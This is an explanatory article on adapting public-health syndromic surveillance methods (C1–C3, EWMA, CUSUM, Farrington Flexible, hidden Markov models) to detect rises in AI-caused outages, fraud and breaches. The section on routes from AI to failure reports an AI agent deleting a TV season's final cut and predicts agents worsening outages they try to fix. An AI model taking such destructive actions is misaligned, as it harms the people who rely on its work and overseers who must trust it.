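# Detecting AI-caused incidents early among ordinary outages, fraud and cyber failures

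## Why might AI-caused failures go unnoticed one at a time?

Harm caused by artificial intelligence may go unnoticed because each case looks like ordinary trouble. Banks, airlines and software companies have always had failed updates, payment errors, scams and break-ins. If AI now causes some of these, the extra cases are mixed in with the usual ones. Health departments developed syndromic surveillance in the 1990s to find outbreaks before diagnoses arrive, by watching early, unconfirmed signs of illness such as the complaints patients bring to emergency rooms. A similar approach might help detect harm from AI.

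An AI-caused incident is a harmful event that would not have happened, or would have been less likely, without an AI system's action or output. Nobody can observe a raised probability in a single event. An engineer who investigates a failed update at one bank finds a faulty setting, corrects it and closes the case. The explanation is correct but incomplete, and it gives the engineer no reason to ask whether forty other banks had similar failures that week. A rise in the total number of failures across banks might prompt someone to ask.

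Even then, a rise in the total does not show which incidents are the extra ones. *Syndromic Surveillance*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the same problem in medicine. If a hospital expects 50 cases of flulike illness and gets 55, no one can tell which five are the excess, so investigators must look into all 55. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues also point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) that some signs of an AI incident are scattered across partner companies, cloud providers and downstream developers, so no single organisation can see them all. Public databases of AI failures help only partly because, according to *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025), they record events "sufficiently visible to be reported, after the fact".

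### Four routes from AI to a failure

**An AI agent acts wrongly.** An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands or changing files. One reportedly deleted the final cut of the coming season of a Swedish reality competition (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). The link to AI is direct, and the event was odd enough to make the news. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), by Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software reliability, predicts that companies will let agents respond first to outages, and that one day the agents will try to repair a complex failure and make it worse. That failure would be harder to trace to AI, because an outside observer might see only a long outage.

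**AI-written code fails.** *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) covers a report suggesting that four in five organisations have had outages caused by AI code. The figure counts organisations, so it doesn't show how many outages AI code causes or whether human code would have caused fewer. AI is a direct cause of an outage if it wrote the faulty lines, but customers see the same error page whether or not it did.

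**A person uses AI to attack or defraud.** In deepfake-enabled fraud, a criminal impersonates someone with an AI-generated face or voice. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of fraud as one of its two case studies. A human intends the harm, and the AI's output contributes directly to it. The victim's bank may record only a transfer that the customer approved.

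**AI changes the workload of people and systems, which then fail.** Forlini (2026) reported in *'A failure of implementation'* that some of the failures during the US outages of November 2026 came from patches for security flaws that AI had uncovered. Because the link to AI is indirect in such cases, the system that breaks may contain no AI for an investigator to find.

The routes therefore differ in how much evidence of AI's role a single investigation can recover. An agent may leave a log of its commands, and a code repository may record which tool wrote a change. A cloned voice on a telephone call may leave nothing in the bank's systems, and an overloaded maintenance team leaves evidence of hurried decisions that few people would connect to AI. Incident totals are most useful for the routes that leave little evidence in individual cases.

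### Watching for outbreaks before the diagnosis

A 1993 outbreak in Milwaukee inspired syndromic surveillance. *Cryptosporidium*, a parasite in the water supply, caused gastrointestinal disease in more than 400,000 people. Investigators later discovered that sales of over-the-counter diarrhoea medicine had more than tripled weeks before health officials knew of the outbreak, according to *Issues in Science and Technology*. Had someone been watching the sales, the reasoning went, the city might have prevented thousands of infections. But the investigators already knew which product to look at when they found the increase.

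New York City set up its first syndromic surveillance systems in 1995, to catch outbreaks of waterborne illness, and added daily monitoring of ambulance calls in 1998. *New York City Syndromic Surveillance Systems*, by Heffernan, Mostashari and colleagues, describes how the programme grew after the attacks of September 2001. An anthrax outbreak that autumn, caused by spores sent through the US mail, sped up the adoption of such systems across the country, writes Kelly Henning of the city's health department in the CDC collection *Syndromic Surveillance* (2004). By 2003 the United States had roughly 100 of them, according to Jahedpari's *Continuous Artificial Prediction Markets as a Syndromic Surveillance Technique* (2020). The reasons were fear of bioterrorism and the electronic records that hospitals had built to make billing easier. *Syndromic Surveillance in Public Health Practice, New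 York City*, also by Heffernan, Mostashari and colleagues, credits the spread of those databases with much of the interest in these systems.

The method uses what sick people do in the days before a laboratory names their disease. They develop symptoms, stay home, perhaps buy medicine, and see a doctor with vague complaints. Each step leaves a record that someone keeps for another purpose. In New York, 48 hospitals covering about 86% of the city's emergency-room visits sent a daily file listing each patient's age, sex, home postal code and free-text complaint. A program searched the complaints for key strings and sorted the visits into syndromes, or broad groups of symptoms. Analysts usually had results before noon. If they found an unusual cluster, staff telephoned the emergency rooms the same day to ask what doctors were seeing. A second feed carried the previous day's sales of flu and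 diarrhoea medicines from 248 pharmacies, about 30% of citywide sales.

None of this is good evidence of any particular disease. A pharmacy may sell more cough syrup because it has cut the price. Laboratory results are far more reliable, but Jahedpari notes that they usually take about a week, and for some diseases that wait uses up most of the time early detection could gain. In an example from Issues in Science and Technology, a contagious agent such as smallpox makes 24 people ill in a first wave and 72 more about ten days later. Health officials who act between the waves could prevent some or all of the second. Acting early could likewise limit the harm from a faulty update that is still spreading between machines, or a scam that is still working.

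So health departments accept weak evidence as a reason to investigate, but not as proof of an outbreak. *Framework for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks*, by Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues, states that a statistical deviation is not enough to define one. It is less certain how many days of warning they gain. *Syndromic Surveillance* (2026), a review in *Epidemiologia*, cites trials in which the indicators gave two to fourteen days' warning ahead of standard laboratory reporting, but it also calls the evidence mixed and says the benefits depend heavily on how each system works.

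### The basic terms, with failed payments as the example

Suppose a bank handles a million card payments on a normal weekday, and about 1,000 of them fail for ordinary reasons, such as expired cards and dropped connections. The daily count of failures is a *stream*, a series of counts over time. Its *baseline*, the count expected when nothing unusual is happening, is 1,000. The bank sets an *alert*, a signal that a count has passed a set threshold, for any day with more than 1,150 failures. An alert may be true or false.

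Suppose a bank's payment system has ten real faults over three years, and the bank receives 40 alerts in that time. Six of the alerts each catch a different fault, and the other 34 are caused by chance or something harmless. The method's *sensitivity*, the share of real events it detects, is 6 in 10, or 60%. Its *positive predictive value*, the share of alerts that correspond to real events, is 6 in 40, or 15%. A lower alert threshold would tend to catch more faults but produce more false alerts, which would raise sensitivity and lower predictive value.

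The predictive value of an alert depends on what kind of event the bank is looking for. If AI contributed to only one of the six faults, the same alerts have a predictive value of 15% for payment faults but 2.5% for AI-caused ones. Buehler and colleagues similarly argue that as long as terrorist attacks remain extremely unlikely, an alarm's predictive value for an attack will stay near zero, however useful the system is for finding influenza.

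Two more terms concern time. *Timeliness* is the time from the start of an event to the first alert. *Reporting delay* is the time between an event and its appearance in the data, and it can eat up much of the warning. Say a bad update goes live on Monday and causes 1,200 failures that day. Some of them reach the count late, because a shop has to notice missing money and complain. On Tuesday the bank knows of only 900 of Monday's failures, which looks like a good day. The known total for Monday passes 1,150 on Thursday. If no other day's count has passed the threshold by then, timeliness is three days, and reporting delay accounts for nearly all of it. (Public-health evaluators often run the clock further: Buehler and colleagues measure from exposure to the disease agent until a public-health intervention begins.)

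The last term is *exposure*, the amount of activity in which an incident could occur. For the bank, this is the number of attempted payments. If 1,500 of 1.5 million payments failed on a busy shopping day, that would raise an alert even though the failure rate is the usual one in a thousand. But 1,000 failures among 600,000 payments on a quiet holiday would not raise one, although the rate has risen by two thirds.

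### Where the comparison with disease holds

AI incidents share these measurement problems. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, argue that any raw count of AI incidents mixes how readily people notice and report incidents, how much people use the systems, and how often a given amount of use leads to harm. A rising count could reflect a change in any of these. Epidemiologists face the same problem when a disease gets more press or more people get tested. Reporting delays also affect both fields, and can be far longer for AI incidents than in medicine. The mean delay was 170 days among 75 autonomous vehicle incidents that Abraham and colleagues took from a public database.

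The most important similarity is that the method works without knowing the cause. An emergency room's count of breathing complaints rises whether the patients have influenza or anthrax, just as the bank's count of failed payments rises whether an engineer or an AI wrote the bad code. The approach is appealing for failures that look routine because nobody has to suspect AI to start counting.

The bank can measure only part of its exposure. It knows exactly how many payments it attempted, which is a better measure than most health departments have. It lacks a similarly exact count of AI-written changes in its suppliers' software or AI-generated scam calls to its customers. Mengesha and colleagues observe that for most types of AI harm, such figures either do not exist or are not public.

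### Where it may break

Henning reported in CDC's collection that the best syndrome definitions were still undetermined in 2004, but health departments were consistently tracking respiratory, gastrointestinal, rash, neurologic and sepsis syndromes. Fever with a rash, for example, is rare and suggests early smallpox. No one has an equivalent list of symptoms for AI. Sidhu and colleagues found no standard classification of AI incidents and no agreement on whether near misses count. They also leave open whether a failure that recurs across many deployments of one model is one incident or many. This is a serious gap for anyone who works with totals, because a bad update that hits 300 banks could be counted as 1 incident or as 300.

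Software also changes much faster than human bodies do. New York's model of ambulance calls could adjust for season, day of the week, holidays and heat waves because those patterns recur. A bank that starts retrying failed payments automatically may cut its failure count overnight, and last year's data then describe a system that no longer exists. A short baseline avoids that problem but can hide slow growth. The city's monitoring of worker absenteeism used only the previous 14 days. If AI adoption pushed failures up by one per cent a week, a baseline that short would rise with them, and the count might never look unusual. Harm that comes from wider use is likely to grow slowly, so it seems to me that designers would have to plan for this drift from the start.

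Another difference is that a fraud ring can adapt as it goes, by spreading its thefts over fifty banks or changing its script once one version stops working. Syndromic surveillance was also developed with terrorists in mind, but once an attacker has released anthrax, the bacteria cannot change the symptoms they cause to stay below a threshold. Such adaptation is a problem only with deliberate misuse, since faulty AI-written code and overloaded maintenance teams do not try to avoid detection.

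The hardest gap to close may be the lack of a laboratory test. After an alert, a health department can collect specimens, and Henning calls diagnostic confirmation a "paramount step", but no equivalent test can show that AI caused a payment to fail. Where an agent acted directly, its logs might show what it did, but Sidhu and colleagues warn that the memory systems of current agents may not support that kind of tracing. Where the link is indirect, attribution depends on whether a team would have decided to rush out a patch if AI had not found the flaw. The 2.5% figure for the imaginary bank assumed that somebody knew which of the six faults involved AI. A real bank could measure how well its alerts find payment faults and still have no way to measure how well they detect AI's involvement.

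## How does an alarm decide that a count is too high?

The bank's threshold of 1,150 failed payments was made up. In practice, an algorithm calculates the threshold from past counts, using the baseline and how far counts usually stray from it. A jump from 1,000 failures to 1,100 would be alarming at a bank whose count hardly moves, but ordinary at one whose count swings by 200 from day to day. The main algorithms differ in which past days they use and in whether they test each day separately or add up evidence over several days.

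### Comparing today with last week

The simplest methods in wide use come from the Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS) of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. *Comparing Aberration Detection Methods with Simulated Data* (Hutwagner, Browne and colleagues, 2005) reports that most methods before 2001 needed at least five years of past data. After the anthrax letters, health departments wanted methods they could use almost immediately. Three EARS methods, C1, C2 and C3, need little more than a week of counts.

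C1 uses the mean and the standard deviation (the typical spread around the mean) of the previous seven days. If Y(t) is the count on day t, then

C1(t) = (Y(t) − mean of days t−7 to t−1) / standard deviation of the same days

and a score above 3 raises an alert. Suppose a small payment company has 9, 12, 10, 11, 8, 13 and 10 failures on seven successive days. The mean is 10.4 and the standard deviation 1.7. If the eighth day brings 16 failures, that is 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, so C1 raises an alert. A count of 15 would score 2.7 and raise none.

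C2 makes the same calculation but skips the two most recent days, so its baseline runs from day t−9 to day t−3. C3 combines three days of C2 scores:

C3(t) = max(0, C2(t) − 1) + max(0, C2(t−1) − 1) + max(0, C2(t−2) − 1)

C3 raises an alert when it exceeds 2. Three days with C2 scores of 1.8, 1.7 and 1.9 give a C3 of 2.4, which triggers an alert even though no single day's C2 score came near 3.

Seven days is a very small sample. If counts followed a bell curve with a known mean and standard deviation, a day would land more than three standard deviations above the mean about once in 740 days. When the algorithm estimates both figures from seven days, that happens about once in 65 days. The counts in the example week also varied unusually little. If failures were independent random events averaging 10.4 a day, about one day in 15 would have 16 or more, so the alert could easily be false. In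 *Comparing syndromic surveillance detection methods*, Fricker, Hegler and Dunfee (2008) tested C1 on a range of simulated streams and had to set its threshold anywhere from 2.7 to 8.2, depending on the stream, to average 100 days between false alerts.

Weekly patterns can also hide a rise in weekday counts. England's telephone health line and out-of-hours doctors get almost twice as many contacts at weekends, according to Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection*. If a stream has 10 failures on every weekday and 20 on each weekend day, its seven-day mean is 12.9 and its standard deviation is 4.9, which puts the C1 threshold at 27.5. A weekday count would have to nearly triple to trigger an alarm. BioSense, a national US system, dealt with this by giving C2 separate baselines for weekdays and weekends.

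A short baseline can still be useful when older data are unreliable. *Primary health care data-based early warning system for dengue outbreaks* describes a system in Brazil that used versions of C1 and C2 with baselines of 8 and 12 weeks, because the COVID-19 pandemic had disrupted the longer record.

### How a slow rise raises its own baseline

The day after the count of 16, C1's baseline includes that count. The mean rises to 11.4 and the standard deviation to 2.6, which moves the threshold from 15.6 to 19.1, so a second day with 16 failures raises no alert. Statisticians call this contamination of the baseline. Salmon, Schumacher and Höhle (2014) show it in *Monitoring Count Time Series in R*, using German salmonella reports from 2011. C1 raised alerts during an outbreak that came from sprouts, but the outbreak then pushed the threshold so high that C1 would have missed a smaller outbreak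 just afterwards.

A slow rise can contaminate the baseline before any alert. If the payment company's failures climb by one a day after the first week, from 11 to 12 to 13 and so on, the count is 16 again on the sixth day of the climb, but this time the score is only 2.0. Once the whole baseline consists of rising days, the score stays at 1.85. It would be the same if failures rose by ten or a hundred a day, because a steeper climb increases the spread within the baseline in the same proportion as the distance between today's count and the mean. After 30 days the company has 40 failures a day, about four times the normal number, and C1 has raised no alert.

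C2's two-day gap helps a little. Its score settles at 2.8, below the threshold of 3, although uneven counts in the first week push it over once, on the eighth day of the climb. C3 raises an alert by the fifth day. Real counts are noisier, so C1 might raise an alert by luck, but the noise also widens the spread and lowers the typical score.

The same thing happened in the simulations by Fricker and colleagues. Among the largest simulated outbreaks, C1 missed a greater share of long ones than of short ones. If it raised no alert in the first few days, the outbreak's own counts filled the baseline and made detection harder every day.

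The obvious remedy is to leave a longer gap between the baseline and today, or to use a fixed baseline from a period that people have checked. Either choice makes the baseline older, which is a drawback when software changes quickly.

### Adding up small excesses

C1 and C2 test each day separately, so five mildly bad days in a row count for no more than one. Two other methods, both from factory quality control, combine evidence from successive days.

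The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) is a running average that gives recent days more weight:

E(t) = w × Y(t) + (1 − w) × E(t−1)

With w set at 0.4, today's count gets 40% of the weight, yesterday's 24% and the day before's 14%. The alert depends on how far this average lies from the baseline mean μ, given the baseline standard deviation σ:

score(t) = (E(t) − μ) / (σ × √(w / (2 − w)))

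The square root accounts for the fact that an average varies less than single counts do. For w = 0.4 it equals one half. If the average starts at 10.4 and the company has 16 failures in one day, E becomes 12.7 and the score is 2.6, just below a three-deviation threshold. A second day with 16 failures raises the score above 4. *A simulation study comparing aberration detection algorithms for syndromic surveillance* (Jackson, Baer and colleagues, 2007) used weights of 0.4 and 0.9. The larger weight makes the method behave almost like a single-day rule.

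The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of excesses. It first converts each count to standard deviations above the baseline, z(t) = (Y(t) − μ) / σ, and then calculates

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − 0.5)

with an alert when S reaches a threshold, here 4. On ordinary days z averages zero, so the subtraction of 0.5 tends to pull the total down. The maximum stops it at zero. Without that floor, a long run of good days could build up a large negative total, and a later rise would have to cancel it first.

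If failures rise by exactly one standard deviation and stay there, each day adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 to the total, so a total that starts at zero reaches 4 on the eighth day. Random variation makes some runs shorter and others longer. *XCHART Statement*, a manual page for the statistics software SAS, gives an average of 8.4 observations to an alert after such a shift, and 335 between false alerts when nothing has changed.

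A single-day rule detects small shifts much more slowly than a CUSUM or EWMA chart. In *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, a rule set at three standard deviations takes 44 observations on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation. A CUSUM with a threshold of 5 takes about 10, as does a suitably tuned EWMA. The simple rule is faster for a sudden jump of three standard deviations, taking 2.0 observations to the CUSUM's 2.6. People often run both charts at once for this reason, according to the chapter.

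The 0.5 comes from comparing the hypothesis that the mean is still at its baseline with the hypothesis that it has risen by δ standard deviations. If counts follow a bell curve, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is δ × (z − δ/2), so a day's count favours a rise when z is above δ/2, which is 0.5 for a one-deviation shift. Whoever sets up a CUSUM must therefore choose in advance how large a rise matters. If they subtract nothing, the total also builds up after trivial rises, so they need a high threshold to avoid false alerts, which delays detection of the rise they cared about.

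Here is the payment company's slow climb again, with a CUSUM that keeps the first week as a fixed baseline:

| Day of the climb | Failures | C1 score (alert above 3) | CUSUM total (alert at 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 13 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 14 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 15 | 1.7 | 5.2 |
| 6 | 16 | 2.0 | 7.9 |

The CUSUM raises an alert on the fifth day. Much of this speed comes from the fixed baseline, since a plain three-deviation rule with the same baseline would raise an alert on the sixth. The running total makes more difference when the rise is small. If failures rose to 12 a day and stayed there, the CUSUM would reach its threshold on the tenth day, while the plain rule would raise an alert only if a day's count reached 16 by chance.

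A moving baseline can also make a CUSUM miss a steady climb. Fricker and colleagues applied a CUSUM to forecast errors. Each day, they fitted a line with weekday effects to up to eight weeks of recent counts, used it to predict that day's count, and added the difference between the actual and predicted counts to a running total. This handles seasonal changes well, but once a steady climb has filled the whole window, the fitted line predicts it exactly and there is no excess to add.

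### Modelling the calendar

With several years of data, an analyst can estimate what each kind of day normally looks like. Jackson and colleagues fitted three years of emergency-room counts with the model

expected count = constant + weekday effect + month effect + holiday effect + trend × time

They then calculated how likely a count at least as high as today's would be under a Poisson distribution, which describes the number of independent random events in a fixed period. A very small probability triggers an alert.

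Many versions model the logarithm of the expected count instead, so that effects multiply. They can also include exposure. For a bank with N(t) attempted payments on day t, the model might be

log μ(t) = log N(t) + constant + weekday + season + holiday + payday + trend × t

Suppose the bank expects 1,000 failures on an ordinary day, 10% more on a Monday and 30% more on a payday. On a Monday payday it expects 1,000 × 1.1 × 1.3 = 1,430. A count of 1,500 would be unremarkable that day, but on an ordinary day it would be 50% higher than expected.

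The exposure term assumes that failures rise in proportion to activity, which can be wrong. *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system* (Simms, Charlett and colleagues, 2025) describes how England's health agency monitored COVID-19 in 316 local areas, at first using the number of tests as exposure. When schools began regular rapid testing in March 2021, the number of tests rose sharply and then fell. About a week after the spike, the agency's model rated more areas red, because fewer tests made the share of positive results look higher. The team dropped the exposure term and used case counts alone. A bank could have the same problem if a merchant submitted a large number of tiny card-verification payments that almost never fail.

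### When failures come in groups

The standard deviation of a Poisson distribution is the square root of its mean. A stream with a mean of 1,000 therefore has a standard deviation of about 32, and a threshold three standard deviations above the mean would be about 1,095. This calculation holds only if the failures are independent of one another.

Payment failures are often not independent. If the bank's 1,000 daily failures come from 250 separate faults that each stop four payments, the mean is still 1,000, but the variance is 4,000 and the standard deviation 63. This is *overdispersion*, more variation in counts than independent random events would produce. Statisticians often write the variance as φ × μ, where φ is 1 for Poisson counts and 4 here.

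If the bank ignores the grouping and keeps its threshold at 1,095, it will be only 1.5 true standard deviations above the mean. Ordinary variation will then cause a false alert about once every 15 days, rather than once every two years as the bank expected. The correct three-deviation threshold is 1,190. *Outbreak detection algorithms based on generalized linear model*, a review, explains that the statistician Paddy Farrington and colleagues introduced "quasi-Poisson" regression for outbreak detection in 1996 because of overdispersion. This method keeps the Poisson model for the mean and estimates φ from the data.

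Past incidents make φ hard to estimate. Watkins, Eagleson and colleagues (2008), in *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus*, studied daily reports of a mosquito-borne disease in Western Australia. The mean was 1.53 cases a day and the variance 13.76, a variance-to-mean ratio of 9. When they removed the periods that two epidemiologists had marked as outbreaks, the mean fell to 0.26 and the variance to 0.31, a ratio of 1.2. The outbreaks had caused most of the apparent overdispersion, so an analyst who leaves old incidents in the baseline will set the threshold too high to detect new ones.

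### The Farrington Flexible method

Farrington Flexible, a revision of the 1996 method, tries to solve most of these problems together. *An Improved Algorithm for Outbreak Detection in Multiple Surveillance Systems* (2013) gives its purpose as fewer false reports without much loss of power to detect outbreaks. The algorithm works on weekly counts and goes through five steps:

1. It takes about five years of past counts and leaves out the latest 26 weeks, so that a recent outbreak cannot contaminate the baseline.
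2. It fits log μ = constant + trend × time + season, with variance φ × μ. The season term has ten levels, one for each part of the year.
3. It looks for past weeks with counts far above the fitted curve, gives them less weight, and fits the model again.
4. It predicts this week's count, μ₀, and calculates a threshold U that ordinary variation would exceed with a small probability, typically 0.5%. For this it uses the negative binomial distribution, which allows for overdispersion.
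5. It calculates the exceedance score X = (Y − μ₀) / (U − μ₀), where Y is this week's count, and raises an alert if X is 1 or more.

If μ₀ is 1,000 and U is 1,170, a count of 1,340 has a score of 2. *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Enki, Garthwaite and colleagues, 2016) explains that an agency monitoring thousands of diseases can rank its alerts by this score, because it measures each excess against the stream's own threshold.

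In the third step, the original method reduced the weight of even moderately high past counts. This shrank the estimated variance and lowered the threshold, and Enki and colleagues identify this reweighting as a main cause of the method's excess false positives. The revised method reduces the weight only of weeks that lie more than about 2.6 standardised units above the curve.

The 26-week gap helps the algorithm detect slow rises, but only if they began recently. For a bank with 7,000 failures a week, a φ of 4 and no earlier growth, the threshold would be roughly 7,440. If failures then began to grow by 1% a week, the count would pass the threshold in the seventh week. But if the growth had already gone on for three years, the algorithm would fit it as a trend and project it forward. Harm that grows with the use of AI could become part of the trend in this way, so I think somebody would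 have to check the trend from time to time, as well as the alerts.

Much less history was available for the COVID-19 version, so it used daily counts, a weekday effect instead of a seasonal one, and a baseline from 56 to 15 days before the current day. A team monitoring fast-changing software would probably need something closer to this than to five years of weekly data.

### Estimating a hidden state

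A hidden Markov model assumes that a stream is in one of two states, ordinary or outbreak, which nobody can observe directly. Each state has its own distribution of counts, and the stream moves between states with fixed probabilities. The algorithm uses the counts so far to calculate the probability that the stream is now in the outbreak state.

Suppose daily failures follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 10 in the ordinary state and 15 during an incident. An incident has a 2% chance of starting on any day and a 90% chance of continuing to the next. A count of 16 is about 4.4 times as likely during an incident as on an ordinary day. After one such day the probability of an incident is 8%, after two in a row it is 31%, and after three it is 65%. Because incidents tend to persist, evidence accumulates from day to day, as it does in the running total of a CUSUM. Watkins, Eagleson and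 colleagues (2009), in *Disease surveillance using a hidden Markov model*, built a two-state model for hepatitis A that gave each postcode area a daily outbreak probability. They treated the mean of each state as uncertain, which allowed for some overdispersion.

### What a baseline for failures, fraud and break-ins must include

Disease counts have weekly and seasonal patterns. Counts of outages, fraud and cyber incidents also follow other calendars, which an algorithm from public health won't account for unless someone adds them.

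The model that sets the expected count should include the dates of software releases. Suppose a bank updates its systems every second Tuesday, and has 1,300 failures on those days against 1,000 on other Tuesdays. A model that adjusts only for the day of the week will expect 1,150 on every Tuesday, so it will tend to raise false alerts on release days and miss real problems on the other Tuesdays. The model should also include the dates of paydays, because the last working day of the month falls on different weekdays. Paydays can affect payment failures because more money moves, and perhaps fraud as well, if criminals time their calls for when accounts are full.

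Holidays change both what happens and what people report. COVID-19 case reports in England fell sharply at Christmas, as reports do in most surveillance systems. Noufaily and colleagues simulated doctors' surgeries that close on public holidays by setting the holiday count to zero and multiplying the next working day's count by 1.5. Fraud reports could show the same dip and rebound if victims notice a theft only when they next check their accounts. An alarm whose baseline includes the dip but not the rebound will raise an alert every January.

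News coverage can have a similar effect. During a large *E. coli* outbreak in Germany in 2011, reports of a different gut infection, campylobacter, also rose. Salmon and colleagues attribute this to greater awareness and more testing, and their model includes a separate term for those weeks. Reports of break-ins might similarly rise after a famous attack, when companies search their logs and find old intrusions.

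Bursts from a shared provider are the hardest to handle. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), a study of 156 serious incidents in services that run large language models, reports that one incident can disrupt thousands of customer requests. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that the main cause of incidents in Microsoft's language-model services was infrastructure, which many customers may share. Suppose a provider outage stops 5,000 of the bank's payments on one day in 30. If the bank treats this as ordinary overdispersion, its standard deviation rises to about 900 and its three-deviation threshold to nearly 3,900, which is far too high to catch anything small. The bank would do better to identify those days from the provider's outage records, estimate φ from the remaining days, and keep a second stream that counts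 each provider outage once.

Adjusting for too many factors can hide harm caused by AI. Suppose AI tools let a company make twice as many software changes, and its failures double as a result. If the model uses the number of changes as exposure, the expected number of failures also doubles, so the model raises no alert. A model without this adjustment can flag the increase. A company needs to run both models if it wants to detect harm from the volume of changes as well as AI-written code that fails more often per change.

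## How small a rise can be found, and at what cost in false alarms?

A lower threshold raises both sensitivity and the number of false alerts. To compare algorithms fairly, researchers therefore set them all to the same alert rate and count how many known outbreaks each finds. Well-documented real outbreaks are scarce, so researchers usually simulate outbreaks and add them to real data.

### 310 outbreaks in Seattle's emergency rooms

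Jackson and colleagues carried out the largest such comparison published up to 2007. They used four series of daily counts from nine emergency departments in the county around Seattle. The series covered respiratory illness (a mean of 60 visits a day), influenza-like illness (35), asthma (10) and hospital admissions for pneumonia (2). The algorithms used counts from 2001 to 2003 as history and were tested on counts from 2004.

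The team simulated 310 outbreaks. Each had between 5 and 50 extra cases, lasted from 1 to 32 days, and followed the shape of a past epidemic, such as the anthrax release at Sverdlovsk in 1979. They added each outbreak to every series, starting on every second day of the year, which made 226,920 test datasets. They set each algorithm's threshold to give one alert per 100 days on the original counts.

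| Algorithm | Outbreaks detected |
|---|---|
| Regression with weekday, month and holiday effects | 54% |
| EWMA, weight 0.9 | 45% |
| EWMA, weight 0.4 | 41% |
| C2 | 39% |
| C3 | 36% |
| C1 | 34% |

Only the regression accounted for the weekly patterns in all four series, which may explain its lead. Its sensitivity still depended heavily on the baseline. It detected 85% of outbreaks in the series with 2 cases a day, but only 28% of outbreaks of the same size in the series with 60. In the influenza series, 35 extra cases on one day doubled the usual count, and the regression caught them 84% of the time. It caught 20 extra cases less than half the time. When the 35 cases were spread over two days, sensitivity fell to between 55% and 74%, depending on the shape of the outbreak.

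All six algorithms did badly on outbreaks that built up slowly. Jackson and colleagues concluded that the algorithms reliably found only large, sudden rises, which an alert doctor or anyone looking at a graph would probably notice anyway.

Even these figures are a little generous, because they include detections that happened by chance. An algorithm that raised alerts at random, once every 100 days on average, would have more than a one in four chance of raising one during a 32-day outbreak. Across all 310 outbreaks, random alerts would detect about 10%. The weakest algorithm detected 11% in the series with 60 cases a day, so it was hardly better than chance there.

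The team had good reason to fix an alert rate rather than a false-alarm rate, because the Seattle counts certainly included real influenza epidemics and so some alerts on the "ordinary" data were true. Records of outages or fraud have the same problem if AI was already causing some incidents in the baseline years.

### What a stricter threshold costs

The loss of sensitivity can be severe when a threshold goes up. In their hidden Markov study, Watkins and colleagues added small simulated outbreaks of hepatitis A, averaging eight cases, to real reports from Western Australia, where there were only 31 cases in 150 days. They tested each method at two false-alarm rates:

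| Method | Detected at 1 false alarm per 20 days | Detected at 1 per 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| C2 | 86% | 11% |
| C3 | 97% | 27% |
| CUSUM for overdispersed counts, 14-day baseline | 97% | 75% |
| Hidden Markov model, 14-day baseline | 100% | 94% |

At the looser setting, C3 looks like the best choice because it took 3.0 days on average to detect an outbreak, compared with 5.0 for the hidden Markov model. At the stricter setting, C3 missed almost three quarters of the outbreaks. However, the hidden Markov model had an advantage because it also used cases in neighbouring postcode areas. The study covered only one disease and one stretch of baseline data.

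Noufaily and colleagues tested each method at its usual threshold, so the false-alarm rates differed. They simulated 16 kinds of series, chosen to represent the more than 12,000 that England's health agency was analysing every day. Farrington Flexible raised an alert on 1.9% of days without an outbreak, or about 7 days a year. The agency's own daily method, a regression called RAMMIE, did so on 4.7% of them (17 days a year), and C3 on 18.8% (69 days).

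Farrington Flexible had a lower false-alarm rate but missed more outbreaks, especially small ones. RAMMIE typically detected outbreaks two to three days earlier. But once Farrington Flexible detected an outbreak, it raised alerts on most of the remaining days, partly because the team ran it on seven-day totals. A bank that wants early warning might prefer RAMMIE, and one that wants a steady signal before it calls in engineers might prefer Farrington Flexible. If all 12,000 English series behaved like the simulated ones, RAMMIE would raise about 560 false alerts a day and Farrington Flexible about 230.

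### The square-root rule

A simple calculation explains why the Seattle algorithms did so much worse on the larger baselines. For independent failures with a baseline of B a day, the standard deviation is √B. On a bell curve, 1% of days lie more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. With an alert rate of one in 100 days, the count therefore has to exceed the baseline by

excess = 2.33 × √B

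For a stream with 100 failures a day, that is 23 extra failures. For one with 10,000 a day, it is 233. (The bell curve is a poor guide for very small counts. With a baseline of 2, the rule gives 3.3 extra events, but the Poisson distribution requires 5.)

An AI-caused rise of exactly 23 failures would trigger an alert only about half the time, because the ordinary failures that day are as likely to be below 100 as above it. A 90% chance of an alert on the first day requires a larger rise:

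| Baseline per day | Excess that triggers an alert | As a share of baseline | Rise with a 90% chance of an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23 | 23% | 38 |
| 1,000 | 74 | 7.4% | 116 |
| 10,000 | 233 | 2.3% | 363 |

Ten times as many failures make the smallest detectable rise about three times larger in number, but about three times smaller as a percentage.

Adding up several days' counts has the same effect. A stream with 100 failures a day has 700 a week, and its weekly total must exceed 700 by 62 to trigger an alert. That is about 9 extra failures a day, compared with 23 for a daily check. But the team has to wait a week for the result, and the rise has to last that long.

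### Pooling can find a rise or hide it

Suppose 100 banks each have 100 failed payments a day, and a regulator can watch either the banks separately or their total of 10,000.

First, a widely used AI coding tool introduces a fault that raises failures by 5% at every bank. Each bank has 5 extra failures, or half a standard deviation, which raises its chance of an alert on any day from 1% to about 4%. The total across all banks rises by 500 failures, or five standard deviations, so the regulator would almost certainly get an alert on the first day.

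Suppose instead that an AI agent at a single bank causes 40 extra failures a day. That bank's own count would have about a 90% chance of triggering an alert. The total across banks would rise by only 0.4%, and its chance of triggering an alert would be about 3%. Each unaffected bank added to the total makes the same number of AI-caused failures harder to detect.

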